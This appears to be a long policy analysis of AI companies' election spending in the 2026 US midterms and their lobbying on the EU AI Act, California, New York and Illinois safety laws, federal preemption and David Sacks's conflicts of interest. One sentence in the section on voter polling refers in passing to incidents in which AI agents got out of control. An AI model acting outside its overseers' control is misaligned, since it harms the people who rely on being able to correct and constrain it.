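The most expensive fight was in Manhattan's heavily Democratic 12th District, where the party's primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. Alex Bores ran there after co-writing the RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version than the one the governor signed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The network supports the final law.

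Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million, mainly because they count different groups. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores and the Public First network spent $15 million for him, roughly $23 million in total. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million in support of Bores. That money came from three AI-focused committees, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), so about $4 million of it probably came from outside the Public First network. Sledge's total, the lowest, is harder to explain because it covers both Leading the Future and the Public First network but is about $2 million less than their combined spending in other reports.

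AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. But these totals exclude the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York City, gave in support of Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's totaled about $18 million, so the two sides' spending was nearly equal.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came a close second. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin thought the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may explain his rise, but so could the $19 million of support he received. The result of one election can't show whether the attacks cost Bores the race or won him more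 votes than they lost.

Even if the attacks defeated him, Leading the Future gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he said he would not take his cues from either of the two big AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

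Public First is open to the same criticism, because it spent $15 million to favor one candidate over another when both wanted AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the network wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of the cause.

### Other primaries

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC. One had lost, and two had not yet had their primaries. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only the one in New York. Kovacevich pointed out that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

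Money is more likely to decide a crowded primary for an open seat, where voters may know little about any of the candidates. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $747,000 supporting a candidate named Gober, nearly half of the advertising spending for him. He won the nomination, as did two other candidates the group supported in crowded Texas primaries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

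Public First may have decided a race in North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by a little more than 1,000 votes before a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). CNBC's later count implies she kept her lead. If the advertising persuaded about 600 people to switch from her opponent to her, it decided the result, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. Public First would then have paid about $2,700 per switched vote.

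Other primary wins are harder to attribute to the spending. Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, and Fox News reported that President Trump had already endorsed two of them. If either of those two won, Trump's endorsement could have helped more than the advertising.

In March, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries. Crypto groups probably account for most of those losses. They spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary, and she won. By CNBC's count, Jesse Jackson Jr. was the only candidate backed by Leading the Future who had lost anywhere.

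### The general election

The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 seats covers the whole election cycle, and most of it went to primaries. According to Sledge, the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny, drawing on the same analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, including about $2.3 million (31%) in competitive races, and that Public First had spent $1.1 million in total.

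All of Leading the Future's spending in competitive races supported Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. Late-reported spending may explain the difference. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

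The nickname may have hurt Graham, but so did her party label. Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI safety. The network spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in his primary, but he lost in November even though his district's new boundaries favoured his party. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent, who lost to a Democrat. Another AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republicans in the Michigan, Maine and Iowa Senate races, and all three lost.

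White calculated that the side supported by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. But $64 million of the money spent on losers came from the crypto industry and went into the Senate race in Ohio. Without that race, the groups spent about $11 million on losers. White also counts the Colorado result as a win for AI money, although she notes that the other AI super PACs probably don't see it as their win.

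### How the networks and OpenAI's chief executive reacted

Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The voters who defeated Republicans backed by Leading the Future also defeated some backed by Public First, so they did not clearly endorse Public First's own candidates.

When Axios asked Leading the Future about Bores's defeat in June, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". By October, the group had reported no new donations for the third quarter, and a colleague of the investor Ron Conway had said Conway regretted his donation, according to Hashim and Irwin.

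Sam Altman told Politico that month that the AI industry's spending on the midterms was clearly not working. According to a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he doubted that political money would improve people's attitudes to AI, and thought the industry should deal with the problems that worry them. He also distanced himself from the investors behind Leading the Future. He was talking about public opinion, so we can't infer whether he thinks the money influences legislators.

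### What a win rate can show

Fairshake, the crypto network, said that its side had won 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million supported losing candidates.

Fairshake's ten wins in those 18 races are about what chance would produce. If the money had no effect and each side had an even chance, Fairshake would win at least ten of them about 41% of the time. The money may still have helped, because its candidates might have been behind without it. The 74 easy wins don't show whether it did.

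Suppose an AI group supports 90 candidates who each have a 99% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance. If its advertising has no effect, the group can expect about 94 wins. If the advertising is very effective and raises the ten candidates' chances to 60%, it can expect about 95. Either total would look impressive, but the difference is too small to show whether the advertising worked. A better measure would compare results in close races with what forecasters expected before the group spent its money.

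A low win rate doesn't prove that the money failed, either. Suppose a legislator has a 95% chance of re-election, and an $8 million attack would cut it to 85%. A group that attacked 20 such legislators would expect three to lose, a 15% success rate, and one of those three would have lost anyway. But each attack would triple the legislator's risk of losing, from 5% to 15%, and their colleagues may notice. If 40 colleagues had planned to support a strict AI bill and ten of them decide it isn't worth the risk, the bill loses a quarter of those supporters.

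Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal of this kind. Public First's signal was that it would support legislators who pushed for AI regulation.

Losing elections can also make a donor less threatening to politicians. After the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit, and the head of the crypto company Coinbase said that being "anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Brown won a seat back in 2026 despite the $64 million spent to stop him. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from fear of their dominance, which the 2026 results have reduced.

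### Whether legislators feel threatened

Accounts of these races don't name any legislator who dropped an AI bill because of a super PAC or admitted to feeling threatened by one. Several politicians instead campaigned against AI super PACs or called for strict limits on AI. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against money from AI super PACs and won a seat in the state Senate, Axios reported. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election. He won, although the Alliance for a Better Future had spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

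Leading the Future has also been inconsistent about whom it rewards. Hashim and Irwin point out that it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. A legislator who saw that would have less reason to fear punishment for supporting a strict bill. The network's silence after Bores lost is also odd, because a group that wants to frighten other candidates would normally advertise that it had beaten one. Before the vote, White had told Michigan Public that whichever side won would make use of its victories.

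These examples are weak evidence that politicians aren't afraid, because the ones who speak out are the ones who aren't. A legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record and has little reason to tell a reporter. The Texas Tribune found that many candidates backed by AI super PACs praise AI on their campaign websites. They might be trying to please a donor, or the donor might have chosen them because they already held that view.

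A researcher could test whether the attack on Bores frightened other legislators by comparing those in safe and vulnerable seats who had similar records on technology. If the attack did frighten them, those in vulnerable seats should have grown quieter about AI afterwards, compared with those in safe seats. The comparison would have to count vulnerability in primaries as well as general elections, since Bores was running in a seat that a Democrat was unlikely to lose in November.

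### What voters think of AI and its political money

An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Rogelberg, who reported the figure, did not give the sample size or the exact question. Rogelberg also cites research by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, with more than 6,000 respondents, which found that AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Voters who distrust AI may therefore still choose a candidate on other grounds, which leaves legislators some room to please donors.

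Rogelberg's article appeared in June, before most of the incidents in which AI agents got out of control, so these figures may understate concern by November. Hashim and Irwin wrote in October that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation, but cited no poll. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Real votes are stronger evidence than survey answers, but a person can oppose a data centre because of the water or electricity it uses and have no opinion on how companies should test their models.

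One poll, by Data for Progress, asked directly about political money. About three-quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters surveyed in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who they knew had received support from an AI super PAC. Bot Mutiny noted that Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against such candidates, paid for the poll. The phrase "AI super PAC" could also cover Guardrails Alliance and Public First, so the result may apply equally to candidates who favour strong safeguards and receive those groups' support.

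The share of voters who would abandon a candidate over AI money must be smaller than the three-quarters in the poll. Some of those respondents would never have voted for the candidate anyway, and others would be slightly less keen but still vote for them. Most voters also never learn who paid for an advertisement. If they had known and cared as much as the poll suggests, Leading the Future's candidates could hardly have won 25 of the 26 primaries decided by July.

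In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost to Don Davis, the Democratic incumbent. White lists the race among the mixed results. Davis was an incumbent in a good year for Democrats, so he may well have won without Guardrails Alliance's spending.

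## How individual AI laws changed under company pressure

Donors to both AI networks try to get the laws they want by helping candidates win elections, but companies also ask officials to change the wording of bills. The companies' letters and lobbying papers often become public later, so anyone can compare the draft, the companies' requests and the final text. As with comments on agency rules, a match between a request and a change suggests influence but does not prove capture.

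### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

Corporate election money plays little part in EU lawmaking, so the AI Act tests what lobbying can do without it. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Earlier drafts suggested that general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 should count as high-risk regardless of how people used them.

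In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI argued. It asked the officials to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for a person's work. It also asked for exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check, and for permission to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

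The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It dropped the amendment OpenAI had opposed and the wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Developers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large amounts of data) instead had a shorter list of duties. They had to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI had also wanted something like the new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions.

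OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper. OpenAI's argument had some merit, since the amendment could have grouped software that writes convincing birthday cards with software that screens job applicants. Microsoft and Google were lobbying for the same general approach, so it is hard to tell how much difference OpenAI made. On this evidence, the 2022 requests look more like ordinary persuasion than regulatory capture.

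Perrigo contrasts OpenAI's private requests with its public calls for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman told US senators that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The two positions are compatible, because someone could want licences for a few very powerful models and fewer duties for GPT-3. But Altman also told reporters that month that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat, which is a kind of pressure a company can apply without donating to anyone.

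### The French and German turn

The Parliament and the member states then had to agree on a final text. By autumn, the Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the member states' talks, supported stricter duties for the most capable models, including safety testing before release and outside audits. On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing a code of conduct for foundation models instead, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

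Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes this change largely to two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had only 22 employees, but it met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after it was founded. Its adviser and main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former digital minister with access to President Macron. In 2022, while he was a minister, O said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules differed from American ones. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

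The founder of another French start-up wrote after a dinner with Macron that he had suggested something one week and the state had announced it the next. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government took up this argument.

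The December 2023 deal kept binding rules for models, which the three governments had wanted to avoid, but dropped most of the duties the Parliament had proposed. All developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency rules, but only those that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power have stricter duties. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable". An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to raise the threshold and widen an exemption for open-source models.

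The governments may not have needed much persuading. Fortune (2023) suggested that France and Germany were mainly protecting their own AI companies, and Aleph Alpha had funding from the German industrial groups SAP and Bosch. A government can reasonably accept lighter rules to support a domestic industry. That argument became less convincing in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. People involved in the negotiations had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, as if Mistral were lobbying on their behalf, but Corporate Europe Observatory cites no evidence that the companies had arranged this.

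Corporate Europe Observatory calls the result regulatory capture. The evidence of influence is strong, because the companies had unusual access and the governments adopted their arguments within months. It is less clear that the public lost out. The Act still regulates the most powerful models, and training runs have grown so much since 2023 that its stricter duties now cover many more models.

### The EU's Code of Practice

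The Act left many details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), this was because legislators added general-purpose AI late, left the provisions vague and had too little time for the usual process of writing technical standards.

Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that developers had much better access than the others. Developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while most other participants followed crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers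 told them only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Developers were outnumbered, but their time with the people writing the text probably mattered more than numbers.

The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination as one of the "systemic risks" that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing it be optional, and the third draft made that change. The third draft also weakened the copyright rules by replacing a duty to check thoroughly whether other companies' datasets respected copyright with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

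The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the papers went to national governments and the drafters may never have read them.

The drafters also gave two reasons for moving risks to fundamental rights off the mandatory list. The first was that other laws dealt better with these risks. CDT, a digital rights group, disputes this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that existing laws leave gaps when the risk comes from the model itself. The second reason, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, so companies that build products on it should be responsible. Meanwhile, the US government was pressing the Commission over the code, which it considered too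 burdensome.

The final version of the code, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's behaviour. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the final draft included important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright but that developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers had leverage because the code was voluntary and would have been useless if nobody signed it. Meta still refused to sign the final version.

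The change on discrimination may be regulatory capture if CDT is right about the gaps in other laws. One test will be whether regulators find a model that discriminates on a large scale but have no law to use against its developer.

### The EU's simplification package

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, asked the European Commission to delay the Act until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or standards were ready. Another association, DigitalEurope, made a similar request for the high-risk rules, and Meta wanted to pause the Act altogether. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws.

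Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the companies' requests. According to The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group, seven of the eight major changes closely matched industry positions. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

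Seven of the eight changes matched lobbyists' requests, but the method made matches likely because the researchers started with changes the Commission had proposed and then looked for lobbyists who had asked for them. If trade associations made 200 requests covering most of the law and the Commission granted eight, every change would match a request even though 96% of the requests had failed. Counting how many requests succeeded would be a better measure of influence. The researchers also think that insurers had more influence than technology companies on one of the eight changes, which concerned automated decisions.

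The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and for those built into other products by a year, to August 2028. The law also makes it easier to use personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Google had asked for a change of this kind.

Companies did not get everything. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late. The law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and it halves a grace period for labelling AI-generated content. The Commission had also proposed letting companies skip registration for systems they themselves judged not to be high-risk, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the official summary of the final law, lists no such change. Meta did not get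 its pause either. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's full enforcement role would still begin in August 2026.

The Council attributes the law to a wider campaign to cut red tape. EU leaders began the campaign in 2024 in response to reports on the European economy by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and the Commission has since proposed ten packages on subjects from agriculture to defence. A campaign that broad would probably have included the AI Act even if no AI company had asked for changes, though the companies may still have influenced which rules the Commission chose to cut. Whether the delay was against the public interest depends largely on how high-risk systems affect people before the rules apply.

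### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, introduced in California in February 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, pay for outside audits and be able to shut a model down. It would also have created a state office for advanced AI and let the attorney general sue a developer over poor precautions without waiting for a disaster.

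In July 2024 Anthropic, now known for supporting stronger safeguards, asked legislators to drop the new office from the bill and rely mainly on penalties after a catastrophe, so that developers could choose their own precautions and pay if those failed. Legislators weakened the bill in response the following month, removing the office and sharply limiting lawsuits before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle this kind of regulation.

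The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed it, as had some university researchers. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models, so his objection to size thresholds can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. It requires much less of developers than the vetoed bill did. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. An earlier version also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.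 Newsom may have favored the milder law because companies preferred it, but an expert group he set up after the veto also recommended starting with transparency.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. Like OpenAI and Google, the company already published a safety framework, so the law mostly required what it was already doing. Companies that want weak rules tend to ask for laws that require little change. But unlike a purely voluntary framework, SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its published commitments.

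The amendments to SB 1047 are good evidence of company influence, though people disagree about whether they made the bill worse. Penalties imposed after harm occurs leave developers free to find the most effective precautions, but they deter less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The veto is not clear evidence of capture, because many people outside the industry supported it.

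### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, introduced in January 2024, required AI developers to disclose information about the data they train on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators changed the bill at each stage. Early revisions broadened the bill by adding disclosures about personal information and about how developers had modified their data. A legislative committee argued that Californians could not make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data went into them. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers.

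Opponents said that some terms were vague, that parts of the bill might not be technically feasible and that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Legislators responded by asking for "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description". After further objections, they let developers give ranges for the amount of data and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. Opponents then said that the bill covered too many kinds of AI and should apply only to high-risk systems. The legislature instead limited it to generative AI and placed the disclosure duty on a system's original developer, even if someone else had modified the system.

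Shen and colleagues conclude that the final law does not guarantee enough disclosure to serve its original purpose and has no enforcement provisions. In a short document, OpenAI said its data includes publicly available material, data from partners and information from users. Google's document was also short, and Anthropic's was the most detailed. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

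Amendments followed objections so closely here that it is hard to doubt the objections influenced them, although Shen and colleagues attribute the objections to opposition groups and lobbyists and don't say which developers were behind them. Some of the objections were also reasonable, since a company can't comply with a duty if it can't tell what the duty requires.

The public may also have lost less from the narrowing than it seems. A writer would need to search the training data to learn whether a developer used her book, and even the stronger drafts required only descriptions of the data. The law is a plausible but weak case of regulatory capture, because the version that companies opposed would have failed at some of the same aims.

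### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The final Act drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It mostly follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

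The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed the Act. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the Act, while Hochul was still deciding what to sign.

Accounts of New York's audit rule differ. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the state removed a requirement for annual audits after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. But *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York still requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply.

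Hochul may have wanted New York's law to resemble California's, since similar laws are easier for developers to follow and for the two states to defend against federal preemption. The changes went in the direction the industry wanted, but the talks were private, so any one change is difficult to trace to a company's request. The case that companies influenced the law is therefore weaker than it is for SB 1047, even though the New York legislature's version lost more of its force.

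### OpenAI's change of position in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois Democrat Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes its central provision as a shield against lawsuits. A developer that met certain conditions would not be liable if its AI model helped to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. According to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, a developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

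OpenAI supported SB 3444, and Munis (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was backing a rival bill. SB 3444 would have mainly benefited careless developers, because a company can be negligent without being reckless. If a developer skipped a standard test to save time and a disaster followed, victims might win damages under ordinary law by showing that a reasonable company would have run the test. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it, or something close to that.

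Within weeks OpenAI had dropped its support for SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes as much stronger. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later called the company's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield. That is hard to accept, since the shield was the bill's central provision. Another possible reason for the change, according to Transformer, is that OpenAI employees had complained to Lehane's team about some of the company's policy positions and its links to Leading the Future.

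Illinois's SB 315 became law in July. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent threat to life. Illinois is also the first state to require annual outside audits. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards, but legislators kept the audits. The bill passed the House unanimously, and five senators voted against it. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later.

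Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that auditors check whether a developer follows its own plan. A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stood to gain from SB 315. Lehane calls OpenAI's state-by-state strategy "reverse federalism", because the state laws are meant to become the model for a federal one. Legislators estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market, and matching laws in all three would spare developers much of the cost of following different rules in each state. But the revenue threshold exempts start-ups, so the law does little to keep new competitors out, and it requires yearly audits, which California and New York do not. Unless the audits turn out to be expensive and useless, SB 315 is a case of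 company influence but not capture, and SB 3444 was not capture either because it did not pass.

Leading the Future also changed its public position. Its non-profit, Build American AI, endorsed SB 315 after the bill had passed, and the super PAC endorsed the RAISE Act after Hochul had signed it. Both endorsements came too late to help pass the laws, so they are weak evidence of how the network would treat the next state bill.

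They did bring the network closer to OpenAI's position and further from Andreessen Horowitz's, since the American Innovators Network had opposed SB 315 too. The director of Build American AI told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of the group's funders, which OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny. OpenAI also says it does not direct the network. The network may have followed OpenAI's lead, or it may have concluded that opposing popular safety laws in an election year was hurting its candidates.

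### Federal preemption

Most of these state laws would lose much of their force if Congress replaced them with a weaker national law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting national safety rules. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state AI laws, and Andreessen Horowitz had long warned against a "patchwork" of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban.

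Senators tried to save the proposed ban on state AI laws by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years. In July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected that it would cancel laws protecting children and consumers, so the industry faced opposition from state governments as well as safety campaigners. Some supporters of the ban voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail, so the Senate was less united than the vote suggests.

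Leading the Future and Build American AI then ran a $10 million campaign for preemption, according to Transformer. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 but did not get enough support.

In December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband funding. A president can't cancel a state law by order, though Birhane and colleagues describe this one as banning state-level AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring.

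The administration has since offered Congress federal online safety rules in exchange for preemption. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) reported in July that there was still no deal. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and the three main bills to regulate advanced AI would all leave stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

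Companies lobbied Congress heavily but did not capture it, because they did not get the law they wanted. The executive order is harder to judge. It gave the industry part of what it had asked for without a vote in Congress, but Trump also had other reasons for it, including competition with China and a general dislike of regulation. If the threat of lawsuits or lost funding leads states to abandon useful safety laws, the order could meet both parts of the definition of capture. Legislatures in poorer states that rely on the broadband money are the most likely to give in.

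## Conflicts of interest inside government

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, helped shape President Trump's order against state AI laws while advising the White House on AI. At the time, he and his firm held stakes in hundreds of technology companies. Several other officials with influence over AI policy have had financial ties to the industry. Public records show roughly what these officials owned, but seldom whether their holdings changed a decision.

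### David Sacks

Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks took the job as a special government employee, a temporary post that limits the holder to 130 days' work a year. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported that he would not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but would have to withdraw from matters that could affect them.

By March 2025, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). In June, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo showing that he was also giving up stakes in large AI companies, including xAI and Meta. But public documents showed that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to *Trump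 tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report republished by Michigan Public.

The number may overstate his conflicts of interest, because "ties to AI" could describe almost any software company by 2025. The value of each stake matters more, as does whether his decisions could change that value. For example, Craft's investments include the defence contractor Anduril, and Sacks co-wrote the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for the Defense Department to use more AI.

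Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver. Sacks got one for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI in June. In the crypto memo, White House counsel David Warrington waived "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever. That wording covers decisions about the industry as a whole, such as a new regulation, but not a contract with one company. Warrington reasoned that Sacks's remaining holdings were minor. Such waivers are also meant to explain why the public benefits from hiring an industry insider.

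Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" with no rigorous, objective analysis behind them. She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer. Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside the government could check the facts the waiver relied on.

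Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He also said the job had cost him a lot of money because he had sold promising investments to take it. The sales count against the idea that he took the job to get rich. The ethics office's approval is less reassuring, because Trump had fired its director a month before the first waiver. An official with no conflicts wouldn't need a waiver, so the office presumably thought the remaining conflicts were too small to matter.

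Craft could also benefit from Sacks's position even if policy did not change. When the AI start-up Vultron announced $22 million in funding, it advertised that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded one of its investors, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

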